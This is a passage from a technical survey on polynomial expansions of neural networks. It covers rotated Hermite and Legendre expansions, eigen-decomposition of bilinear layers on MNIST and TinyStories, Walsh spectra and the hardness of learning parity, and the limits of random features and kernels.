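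Much of the overlap comes from keeping the old polynomials on the new axes. The sum of 12 uniform inputs is already close to Gaussian, and rescaling it to variance 1 and using Hermite polynomials reduces the overlap between degrees 1 and 3 from 0.44 to 0.04. Hermite polynomials are therefore a good choice for a direction spread over many independent inputs, whatever the inputs' distributions. If the direction combines only a few inputs, applying the Gram–Schmidt process to the powers of the projection works better.

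*Gradient-informed basis adaptation for Legendre Chaos expansions* (Tsilifis, 2016) avoids the problem when there is only one direction, w. If F is the cumulative distribution function of w·x, then ζ = 2F(w·x) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1, so ordinary Legendre polynomials in ζ are orthonormal. But F distorts the function, so the expansion can need a higher degree. A quadratic function of one projection of 10 inputs has degree 2 in the original coordinates, with at most 66 terms, but Tsilifis needed degree 20 in ζ, or 21 terms. Polynomials orthonormal for w·x itself would need only three terms.

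Tsilifis tested the method on a simulation of ammonium moving through a porous column, with five uncertain inputs. He used 241 runs for a rough expansion in all five inputs, found the direction from its gradient matrix, and used another 33 runs for the one-dimensional expansion. The one-dimensional expansion, which took 274 runs in total, matched the distribution of the output better than full expansions built from 801 or 2,433 runs. The full expansions also gave some impossible negative concentrations.

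However, the 33 runs use inputs on the line through the origin along w, and these can lie outside the permitted range. In the 10-input example, the largest entry of w in magnitude is −0.668 and the projection can reach 2.61, so one of the inputs at that point on the line would be −1.75. For a network, such a point may not resemble the data at all.

### Checks before accepting a rotated expansion

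Like the top eigenvalue, the new expansion f̂ needs testing on fresh inputs. The basic measure is the share of variance explained, 1 − E[(f − f̂)²]/Var(f). Papers on polynomial chaos often divide the error by the root mean square of the output instead, which can mislead when the output has a large mean. If the output has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, always predicting the mean gives a relative error of about 20% while explaining none of the variance.

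If some variance is missing, either the directions are wrong or the expansion has too few terms. To find out which, keep the part of x inside the learned subspace and replace the rest with that of another random input x″:

x′ = Px + (I − P)x″,

where P is the projection onto the subspace. For Gaussian inputs,

E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f))

is exactly the share of variance that no function of the learned coordinates can explain. For h₂(w·x) and an estimate with squared overlap 0.90, it is 19%, which accounts for everything that the single coefficient missed. For a ReLU without a bias and with the exact direction, it is zero. An expansion of that ReLU up to degree 2 still misses 3.3% of the variance, so the remedy is a higher degree, not another direction.

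Replacing the rest of the input at random can reveal dependence that setting it to zero would hide. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ equals z₁ whenever z₂ = 0, so in runs along the z₁ axis it would look like a function of z₁ alone, although half the variance comes from the product. With real data, however, x′ may be an unnatural mixture of two inputs, which could itself cause a large change in the output. If there are only one or two learned coordinates, an alternative is to compare the outputs for pairs of real inputs that nearly agree in them.

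The expansion should also be stable from one sample to another. Zeng and Ghanem repeated the borehole fit on 100 separate sets of 150 runs. The error in the output distribution averaged 2.6% and never reached 5%. Comparing coefficients directly can make a stable result look unstable. Reversing an axis changes the sign of every term of odd order in that axis's variable, and rotating the axes within the subspace mixes terms of the same degree. It is safer to compare the subspaces, the energy at each degree, and the predictions on a common set of inputs.

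The count of terms has to include the r(d − r) numbers that specify the subspace. If the expansion is short only along particular axes within the subspace, specifying those axes takes another r(r − 1)/2 numbers.

| Function | Fixed basis | Rotated terms | Numbers for the rotation | Rotated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole, degree 3 | 120 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Space structure, degree 3 | 2,925 | 35 | 80 | 115 |
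| h₂(w·x), a hundred equal weights | 5,050 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| h₂(x₁), a hundred inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping all the rotated axes, as the iterative algorithm does while it runs, would cancel most of the saving. A full rotation of a hundred axes takes 4,950 numbers, almost as many as the 5,050 degree-2 coefficients it is meant to replace.

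## A worked case: quadratic layers trained on digits and text

Many of the examples so far were quadratic functions, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Some trained networks also contain layers whose outputs are exactly quadratic. For these layers, we can compute the coefficients directly from the weights, without sampling or truncating the expansion.

### From the weights to one matrix

A bilinear layer multiplies the input by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

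g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Many current language models use almost the same layer, called a gated linear unit, which also applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors. In a bilinear layer, hidden unit a computes (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are the a-th rows of W and V. An output that adds up the hidden units with weights uₐ is therefore

f(x) = Σₐ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx,  with Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ.

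Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q the interaction matrix. Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) affects the output, so we can make Q symmetric by replacing both entries with their average. Two layers then compute the same output exactly when they have the same Q, however many hidden units they use. To include biases, we can append a constant 1 to the input, which adds linear and constant terms.

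For a 784-pixel image, Q has 307,720 distinct entries. A unit that compares the image with a single template of a hundred pixels and squares the result has 5,050 of them non-zero, like h₂(w·x), and each one shows only that two pixels belong to the same template. The eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of Q are easier to read. They turn the output into a sum of squares,

f(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …,

with no products between different projections. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so for images it is itself an image. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest size gives the matrix of rank k that is closest to Q in total squared error.

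Because of the square, an eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary. An input that overlaps only with the positive part of the pattern gives a large term, and so does one that overlaps only with the negative part. If an input overlaps equally with both, the two contributions cancel and the term is zero.

### Reading the digit 5

Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST. A linear embedding B turns the pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer follows, and a linear readout produces ten scores. To see how the network recognises a 5:

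1. Take the readout weights for the digit 5, one per hidden unit, as the uₐ.
2. Add up the matrices uₐwₐvₐᵀ and make the sum symmetric. This gives a 512 × 512 matrix Q.
3. Compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Turn each eigenvector e into an image by computing Bᵀe.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, at slightly different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones mostly respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as those of the gap between trouser legs.

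A task with a known answer is a better test, because it's easy to see patterns in pictures like these. Pearce and colleagues used one from a public interpretability challenge, where a network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. This rule is close to an even function of one projection. The matrix for the difference between the two scores had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target picture. The challenge's original network was not bilinear, so they trained their own, which needed biases to learn the threshold for "true".

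### How few eigenvectors, and how stable

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, measured how many eigenvectors the digit network needs to stay accurate. Keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and this drop shrank roughly exponentially with the number kept.

Networks trained from different random starting weights learned similar patterns. The leading eigenvectors from two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values for larger networks. Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, although any two smooth, digit-like images would score higher. Similarity was lower between networks of very different sizes, at 0.5 to 0.6 for the leading eigenvectors of networks with 30 and 300 embedding dimensions.

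Training choices strongly affected how readable the patterns were. Without regularization, many eigenvectors had large values at the edges of the image, where pixels are almost always black. Adding Gaussian noise during training removed these values. In the earlier version, noise at every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, but adding weight decay as well cancelled the gain. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made little difference. Shifting the training images by up to 7 pixels split single patterns into several copies at different positions, and it smoothed the edge artefacts but did not remove them.

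Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues. The effect of noise is less clear, because Pearce and colleagues write in the main text that it lowers the number, but the measurements in their appendix show it rising. They measure the number as (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ², a participation ratio with the eigenvalues' absolute values as the shares. Noise also confined each eigenvector to fewer pixels.

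Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a mistake, without running the network. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image might also activate patterns for other digits, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. They therefore computed a mask that has dot product 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other leading eigenvectors in a set. The mask doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pixel values in random order, and pushed the network towards answering 3. For a network trained without noise, a mask could work with only edge pixels that are active in less than 1% of images.

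### The matrix under the input distribution

So far nothing has depended on how often different inputs occur. The Hermite coefficients do depend on it, and for Gaussian inputs the relation is exact. Suppose x has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z is whitened. Then

f(x) = zᵀΣ^(1/2)QΣ^(1/2)z.

The degree-0 coefficient is the trace of QΣ, and the degree-2 coefficient matrix is

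M = √2 · Σ^(1/2)QΣ^(1/2).

The factor √2 comes from the normalisation of h₂. All other coefficients are zero. If Σ is the identity, M is just √2Q, and adding up the energies gives

E[f(x)²] = 2‖Q‖² + (tr Q)²,

where ‖Q‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, derive a general formula for polynomial networks that reduces to this one at degree 2.

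If Σ is invertible, Q and M depend on the same subspace of projections of x and have the same numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but they can divide the subspace into different directions and rank them differently. An example is f(x) = 2x₁² + x₂², where the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

| | First projection | Share | Second projection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of Q | x₁ | 80% | x₂ | 20% |
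| Eigenvectors of Σ^(1/2)QΣ^(1/2) | 0.72x₁ + 0.33x₂ | 99.1% | 1.50x₁ − 1.63x₂ | 0.9% |

Each share is a squared eigenvalue divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Under the input distribution there is almost only one feature, because x₁ and x₂ usually rise and fall together, even though Q appears to have two separate ones. This matters when dropping terms, since keeping 2x₁² and a constant misses 13% of the variance of f, while keeping the first projection in the bottom row misses 0.9%.

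If the inputs have a nonzero mean μ, M stays the same, but a linear part appears with coefficients 2Σ^(1/2)Qμ. Images whose mean has not been subtracted can therefore put a lot of energy into degree 1, even though the layer computes only products. Real images are also not Gaussian, so M needs the corrections for overlapping polynomials described earlier.

On MNIST, the two matrices differ most visibly at the edge pixels. These pixels can have large entries in Q, but they vary so little in the data that they almost vanish from M. M accurately reflects how little they contribute to the output on ordinary digits, but Q is more useful for predicting what happens if someone changes them, as the adversarial masks did. Adding noise to the inputs during training brings the two matrices closer because it gives every pixel some variance, so large weights on the edges start to affect the training error.

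Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ignore the data for this reason. They compare two networks by the cosine between their weight tensors, after removing differences that don't affect the function. In one test they trained a bilinear network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and then taught it to answer 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. It did so on 96% of stamped images, and the training hardly affected its answers on clean ones. They scored each similarity measure by how much more similar checkpoints were when they came from the same period, before or after the change, than when they came from different periods. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a score of 0.09. Comparing weights gave 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the output for 9 alone.

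Eigenvectors of Q are less well defined than eigenvectors of M in one respect. In a network with an embedding, multiplying B by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in W and V leaves the function the same. But it can change the eigenvectors of the 512 × 512 matrix Q and the images made from them. Computing M from the pixel matrix BᵀQB avoids this. The similarity between training runs suggests that training settles on roughly the same choice each time, at least for these small networks.

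### Ordinary networks with a quadratic fit

Most networks are not bilinear, but one can approximate them with the closest quadratic function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives this function for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. It is the network's Hermite expansion cut off after degree 2. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, and one can compute the fit's eigenvectors as for a bilinear layer.

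They measured this on samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, which resembles the real images more closely than a single Gaussian does. They could not compute an exact fit to the mixture, because the covariance matrix of all the products of two pixels has about 95 billion entries. For a single Gaussian, whitening would have made this matrix diagonal, whatever the covariance of the pixels. For the mixture, they started from the coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs and adjusted them by gradient descent on samples.

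The linear part of the approximation was important. Removing its ten directions, out of 784, from the images reduced the original network to roughly chance accuracy, although people could still read the digits.

### Text

In a language model, the inputs to a layer are internal activations, so the eigenvectors can't be viewed as images. Pearce and colleagues first tried a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They used the weights for the word "swim" minus the average for nine other verbs as the output direction, because "swim" alone had mostly brought up grammar that applies to any verb. One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals. A strong negative one responded to swimming-related words earlier in the text, perhaps to correct simpler predictions made elsewhere in the model. The top positive eigenvector responded both to "love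 to", which can precede many verbs, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

Deeper models need output directions other than words. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a six-layer TinyStories model, they chose a feature that is active on words like "not" and makes words like "good" more likely to come next. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

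As with (u·x)(v·x), eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign suggest a product of two projections. Here the two terms together equal 1.28 times the product of projections onto two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.03). This fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that input features for negative sentiment and negation have little effect alone but activate the output together. "Negative sentiment times negation" is easier to understand than a difference of two squares. The two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such simple cases are.

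They also checked many features at once in models with 162 million and 335 million parameters trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the dictionary of features. Training a sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed. A layer can therefore look simple or complicated depending on which outputs one examines.

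### More layers

Each added quadratic layer doubles the highest possible degree, so three layers can reach degree 8. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg handled two layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first. With 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and a third layer would raise that to 27 million.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth by finding the important directions at each connection between layers while taking the whole network into account. On a three-layer SVHN network, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Decomposing each layer on its own had given estimates of 83 to 229 effective dimensions for the connections, compared with 2 to 13 under the new method.

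The network was also simpler than its depth suggests, because about 90% of the size of the interactions in the first two layers came from products with the constant input, which are linear. Most of the quadratic computation happened in the last layer, so its eigenvectors could be traced back to recognisable digits. Dooms and colleagues ranked the directions by the weights alone and left the input statistics to later work, so the difference between Q and M applies here too.

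Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that bilinear layers learn the directions of Q independently, which would make it easier to remove one skill without damaging others. Their proof assumes that the weights start small and aligned with the target's directions, and that the loss is the squared difference between Q and the target matrix. With correlated inputs, the prediction error weights that difference by Σ, so the directions can influence each other during training.

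### Eigenvectors that need not be at right angles

If two of a network's real features overlap, a decomposition into perpendicular eigenvectors has to mix them or split them up. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead fit a dictionary of directions that may overlap, and build each quadratic feature from a few squared projections onto them. When they applied the method to activations of the language model Qwen 3.5, one feature responded to years, and another was positive on "for example" and negative on other uses of "for".

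Features built from several squared projections reconstructed the activations better than features with only one. Different versions of the method found the same subspace but different dictionary entries. These features describe the activations that occur in Qwen, whereas an interaction matrix describes how a layer computes its output.

### The cost of a quadratic layer

A bilinear layer performs slightly worse than the usual alternatives. ReGLU and SwiGLU in the table are gated linear units with different nonlinear functions.

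| Test | Bilinear | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories loss, equal data | 1.337 | ReGLU 1.332, SwiGLU 1.321 |
| TinyStories loss, equal training time | 1.337 | ReGLU 1.337, SwiGLU 1.336 |
| SVHN accuracy, one layer | 83.8% | ReLU 85.7% |
| SVHN accuracy, four layers | 86.5% | ReLU 88.0% |

In the TinyStories test, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained larger language models, with about 500 million parameters, and found practically no difference between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. When the attention layers, which move information between words, were also made polynomial, the models needed about 4% more training data. After allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, Riggs estimates that these models are anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than standard ones.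 The polynomial versions did much worse at smaller sizes, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for standard models.

Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually removed the nonlinear function from its gated layers while training it on 400 million more tokens (words or pieces of words). Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy given the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

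## Number of coefficients against size of network

In the examples so far, small networks often had many coefficients. A hundred equal weights, for instance, produced 5,050. With random bits as inputs, the number of coefficients can be exponentially larger than the size of the network. However, some functions have one coefficient but need many neurons.

### Majority, inner product and parity

A threshold neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum, so a single one can compute the majority vote of seven bits, each 1 or −1. The vote has 64 non-zero Walsh coefficients, one for each product of an odd number of bits. The coefficient of x₁ is the average of x₁ times the vote. This product is 1 when the other six bits tie, because x₁ then decides the vote, and it averages to zero otherwise, because x₁ makes no difference. The coefficient is therefore the probability of a tie, which is 20/64 = 5/16.

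| Degree | Coefficients | Size of each | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5/16 | 68.4% |
| 3 | 35 | 1/16 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 21 | 1/16 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 1 | 5/16 | 9.8% |

The inner product modulo 2 takes two strings of n bits and counts the positions where both have a 1. It outputs +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. If −1 stands for a 1 and +1 for a 0, a single position with bits a and b contributes the factor

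½(1 + a + b − ab),

which is −1 only when a = b = −1. The whole function is the product of n such factors. Multiplying them out gives all 4ⁿ Walsh functions, each with a coefficient of size 2⁻ⁿ. A circuit needs only n AND gates and n − 1 XOR gates. For two 50-bit strings, that makes 99 gates and about 10³⁰ coefficients.

A function of one projection can have a completely flat spectrum. Kůrková, Savický and Hlaváčková (1998), in *Representations and rates of approximation of real-valued Boolean functions by neural networks*, give an example on d bits, where d is even. The output is −1 if the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and +1 otherwise. All 2^d coefficients have the same size, 2^(−d/2), so keeping half of them loses half the energy. But the output depends only on the number of 1s, and one hidden layer of at most d + 1 threshold neurons computes it exactly.

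Parity, the product of all the bits, is itself a Walsh function, so it has only one nonzero coefficient. The standard threshold network for parity on n bits has n neurons, one for each count of 1s from 1 to n. Each neuron switches on when the count reaches its number, and the output weights alternate in sign, so every additional 1 reverses the output. The number of neurons needed depends on the activation function. A single neuron with a cosine activation could compute parity, because cos(πk) is +1 when k, the number of 1s, is even and −1 when k is odd.

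| Function of 20 bits | Non-zero coefficients | Size of each | Threshold neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the count modulo 4 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,024 | 10, in one hidden layer |
| Inner product of two 10-bit strings | 1,048,576 | 1/1,024 | 20, in two hidden layers |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 20, in one hidden layer |

The first two functions have the same coefficient sizes, but they probably differ a lot in how hard they are for a single hidden layer. Kůrková and colleagues use a bound on the average product of the inner product f with any threshold neuron g, which is at most of order 2^(−n/3). If f = Σ uᵢgᵢ, then

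1 = E[f²] = Σ uᵢ E[f gᵢ] ≤ (Σ |uᵢ|) · max |E[f gᵢ]|,

so the output weights must add up to at least the order of 2^(n/3) in absolute value. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs either exponentially many neurons or exponentially large output weights. In 1998, Kůrková and colleagues left open whether large weights could keep the number of neurons small.

### Why gradient training can fail on parity

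A network that can compute parity may still fail to learn it. In the usual explanation, the possible targets are the products of the bits in each subset of the n input bits. These 2ⁿ products are orthonormal. With squared error, the target affects the gradient only through its average product with a function of the input that depends on the current weights. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these averages over all 2ⁿ targets add up to the mean square of that function. For a typical target, the effect on the gradient is therefore exponentially small in n.

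This shows that some parity is hard for any given training method, but it doesn't show that a particular one is, such as the product of all n bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, close this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. For the weight on input xᵢ, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore proportional to

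E[x₁x₂⋯xₙ · xᵢ · 1{w·x + b > 0}],

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Since xᵢ² = 1, this is a coefficient of a threshold function on the product of the other n − 1 bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove a new result on how such coefficients decay. They conclude that gradient descent with small random perturbations learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimum size.

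The coefficient on the product of all 15 bits depends on the weights. For a majority vote, which weights the bits equally, it is 0.21. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, its root mean square is about 0.0026. A random starting network is very unlikely to have the equal weights that would give a clear signal.

The failure can happen even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers a different kind of network, a tree of small multiplication tables in which n − 1 XOR nodes compute parity. Its theorem rules out minimum-norm local minima that are worse than the best solution, but gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. There are downhill paths from one half-learned state, but they all have order at least n/2, so the loss is almost flat where they start.

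### Threshold neurons and low degrees

The majority vote has most of its energy at low degrees, and a weaker version of this holds for every threshold neuron. The proof uses noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each input bit flips independently with a small probability δ. For a function with outputs ±1, this is

NS(δ) = ½ Σ_S (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|) · c_S²,

where c_S is the coefficient on the product of the bits in S. Each bit in a product reduces its expected agreement with the original by a factor 1 − 2δ, so noise affects high-degree terms most. With δ = 5%, the majority vote of seven bits changes 9.5% of the time and their parity 26% of the time. For the parity of a hundred bits, or the inner product of two 50-bit strings, the figure is almost 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

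A threshold neuron is much more stable. Its noise sensitivity is at most √δ when 1/δ is a whole number, regardless of its weights and the number of inputs:

1. Let m = 1/δ and put each bit at random into one of m groups. Flipping all the bits in one group then flips each bit of the input with probability δ.
2. Give every group a random sign that multiplies all its bits. With the bits otherwise fixed, the neuron is a threshold function of these m signs.
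3. For a threshold function, the probability that reversing one sign changes the output is the absolute value of that sign's degree-1 coefficient.
4. The squares of the m degree-1 coefficients add up to at most 1. Their absolute values therefore average at most 1/√m, which is √δ.

Setting δ = 1/k turns this into a bound on the energy at high degrees. Every term of degree k or more contributes at least 0.43 times its energy to the noise sensitivity, so a threshold neuron has at most 2.3/√k of its energy at those degrees. For k = 100 this limit is 23%, even with a million inputs. The majority vote has much less energy at those degrees than the bound allows, but the bound holds for every choice of weights.

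The regularity weakens as neurons are added. If a ±1 output depends only on s threshold neurons, it can change only when at least one of them changes, so its noise sensitivity is at most s√δ. It follows that at most a fraction 2.3s/√k of its energy lies at degree k or above. Parity of n inputs has all its energy at degree n, so any network that computes it from one layer of threshold neurons needs at least about 0.43√n neurons in that layer, whatever the later layers compute.

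*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) shows that wide hidden layers can also concentrate their energy at low degrees if few neurons are active at once. In trained language models, an input may activate as few as 3% of the neurons in a layer. For random bits and weights of bounded size, the paper proves that the average degree, weighted by energy, is at most of order k⁴√n log(ns), where n is the number of inputs, s is the number of neurons and k is the most that can be active at once. If k is fixed, regression on low-degree products can learn such a layer in time only somewhat worse than polynomial in n and s. This guarantee fails if all s neurons can be active at once, because the layer can then compute the parity of up to s bits.

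### Adaptable neurons and fixed functions

Exact counts can exaggerate the difference between a network and its expansion, because many of the coefficients may be too small to matter. A fairer comparison measures how quickly the error falls as terms are added. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared n neurons, whose incoming weights can adapt to the target, with n functions chosen in advance, where only the multipliers can adapt.

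Barron's targets are functions f for which the constant

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, where f̂ is the Fourier transform. This limits how much of f consists of rapid oscillations. With n adaptable neurons, the squared error is at most of order 1/n. With n fixed functions, the worst squared error over all targets with the same bound on C_f is at least of order (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. The table shows how many more terms each method needs, according to these rates, to reduce the squared error by a factor of 10.

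| Inputs d | Adaptable neurons | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 10 | 10 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
| 100 | 10 times as many | 10⁵⁰ times as many |

The 1/n rate comes from random sampling. The Fourier transform expresses f as a mixture of waves, each of which depends on one projection ω·x. Each wave can be written as a weighted sum of step-shaped neurons with total weight proportional to |ω|, so f is a weighted average of neurons whose size depends on C_f. If each neuron in this average has mean square at most b², then drawing n of them at random and averaging them gives an expected squared error of at most (b² − E[f²])/n. At least one selection of n neurons must therefore have a squared error no larger than this bound. Kůrková and colleagues credit this argument to Bernard Maurey.

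The dimension d can still matter through C_f, which grows exponentially with d for some functions. For a function of one projection g(w·x), where w has length 1, C_f does not depend on d because the Fourier transform lies along a single line. The lower bound for fixed functions concerns the worst target in the class, so it leaves open whether a simple target, such as a single neuron, is hard to approximate with them.

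### One ReLU neuron from random features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019) prove in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that a single ReLU can be hard in this sense. They consider sums u₁f₁(x) + … + u_r f_r(x), where the functions fᵢ are random features drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the target, and training adjusts only the multipliers uᵢ. Very wide networks can behave almost like these sums in practice. With standard random starting weights, gradient descent may hardly change their first layer, so most of the learning happens in the output weights.

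Even a linear function can require many more neurons when their directions are chosen in advance. One adaptable linear neuron can represent w·x in 100 dimensions. Fifty random linear functions span only half the dimensions, so on average their best combination misses half of w's squared norm. Yehudai and Shamir prove that in d dimensions, with at most d/2 random linear functions, the loss is at least 1/4 with overwhelming probability.

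For a ReLU the cost can be exponential. Let the target be max(0, w·x + b), with standard Gaussian inputs, a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable bias. If the random features achieve a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then

r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the multipliers must therefore be exponential in d. For features computed from random projections of the input, including deep networks with random weights, this holds for every direction w. For arbitrary features, including those of kernel methods, it holds for at least one w. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the limit on the multipliers is unnecessary.

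The proof uses a function much harder than a ReLU, a zigzag wave ψ(w·x) made by adding about 6d² ReLUs with the same direction, evenly spaced biases and alternating signs. If w has length d, the wave goes up and down many times over the typical range of w·x, and its energy lies around degree 2.5d². Functions of different directions overlap less as their degree rises, so waves in different random directions are almost orthogonal, and there are exponentially many of them.

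A fixed function f can't have a large inner product with all these waves, because the squared inner products would add up to more than f's energy. For a wave in a random direction, the average squared inner product is at most 20·E[f²]·exp(−cd), for another constant c > 0. A combination of random features with moderate multipliers is then almost uncorrelated with the wave, so it can't approximate the wave well. The wave is a sum of only about 6d² ReLUs, so accurate approximations of each ReLU would add up to a good approximation of the wave. At least one of the ReLUs must therefore be hard for random features to approximate.

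The accuracy in the theorem is extremely high relative to the size of the target. Rescaling w to length 1 turns an error of 1/50 into 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a hundred inputs. Fixed functions do well at modest accuracy, since the Hermite polynomials up to degree 2 capture almost 98% of an unbiased ReLU's energy. A ReLU with adjustable weights can fit the target exactly, and gradient descent can find those weights easily.

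### How many samples a fixed kernel needs

Kernel regression has the same limitation, because the similarity measure determines in advance which functions are easy to learn. Rizzi and colleagues calculate how this affects the number of samples needed to learn targets g(v·x) with Gaussian inputs. Their kernels are polynomials in the inner product of two inputs, so when the input variances are equal, no direction is easier to learn than another. Learning the degree-m part of the target then takes on the order of dᵐ samples, whether its energy lies on one coefficient or on thousands.

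With unequal variances, alignment matters. Let the variances σᵢ of the principal components follow the same power law i^(−α) as before. The kernel has an eigenvalue for each product of Hermite polynomials, and a larger eigenvalue means that fewer samples are enough. To leading order, the eigenvalue for multi-index β of degree m is

λ_β = h_m · m! · σ₁^{β₁} ⋯ σ_d^{β_d},

where h_m is the kernel's own coefficient at degree m. For d = 100 and α = 0.5, the first component has variance 0.054 and the last 0.0054. A target h₂ along the first component therefore has an eigenvalue 100 times that of the same target along the last, and for h₄ the ratio is 10,000.

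The table gives the resulting learning curves, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of noise in the training outputs. The last column is for regression without a penalty.

| Direction of the target | Equal variances | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | dᵐ samples | d^(m/2) samples | error falls like 1/n⁴ |
| Last component | dᵐ samples | dᵐ samples | slightly more than dᵐ samples |
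| Random direction | dᵐ samples | dᵐ samples | error falls like 1/n |

The first two targets each have exactly one coefficient at each degree that g contains, but for α = 0.5 and d = 100, learning the degree-4 part takes on the order of 10,000 samples for one and 100 million for the other. For α = 2, even a random direction is learnable at a steady rate, because most of the variance of v·x comes from a few components. A fixed penalty raises the requirement for the last component further, to d^(2m) samples.

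Noise in the training outputs adds a separate error. With α below 1 and no penalty, this error peaks when the number of samples is close to d, d², d³ and so on, as the regression begins to fit all the polynomials of the next degree. With equal variances, these peaks coincide with the points where the target's next degree becomes learnable. If the target lies along the first component, the regression learns it earlier, between the peaks. Larger α flattens the peaks.

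The results for single-index targets depend on a conjecture that the kernel's true eigenfunctions can be replaced by Hermite polynomials when calculating the error. Numerical tests by Rizzi and colleagues and experiments on image data by Karkada and colleagues support this conjecture. Changing the fitting method is unlikely to help much. Lecué, Li and Shang (2026) show in *Sharp convergence rates for Spectral methods via the feature space decomposition method* that, under broad conditions, a family of methods including ridge regression and gradient descent on fixed features can't overcome the information exponent barrier.

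### The kernel after one gradient step

A network can avoid these limits by changing its features during training. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) calculate what a single large gradient step does to a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is g(w·x) plus noise, and g has a non-zero degree-1 coefficient. After the step, ridge regression on new samples fits the output weights.

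To a good approximation, the step moves every neuron's incoming weights along the same vector, Σ yᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the training output for input xᵢ. This is the degree-1 estimate of w from earlier, up to scale. The size and sign of each neuron's movement depend on its random output weight, so some neurons move towards w and others towards −w. The incoming weights stay centred on zero but vary more along w than in other directions. Lobo and colleagues prove that a Gaussian distribution with covariance Γ/d describes them well enough to calculate the new kernel, where

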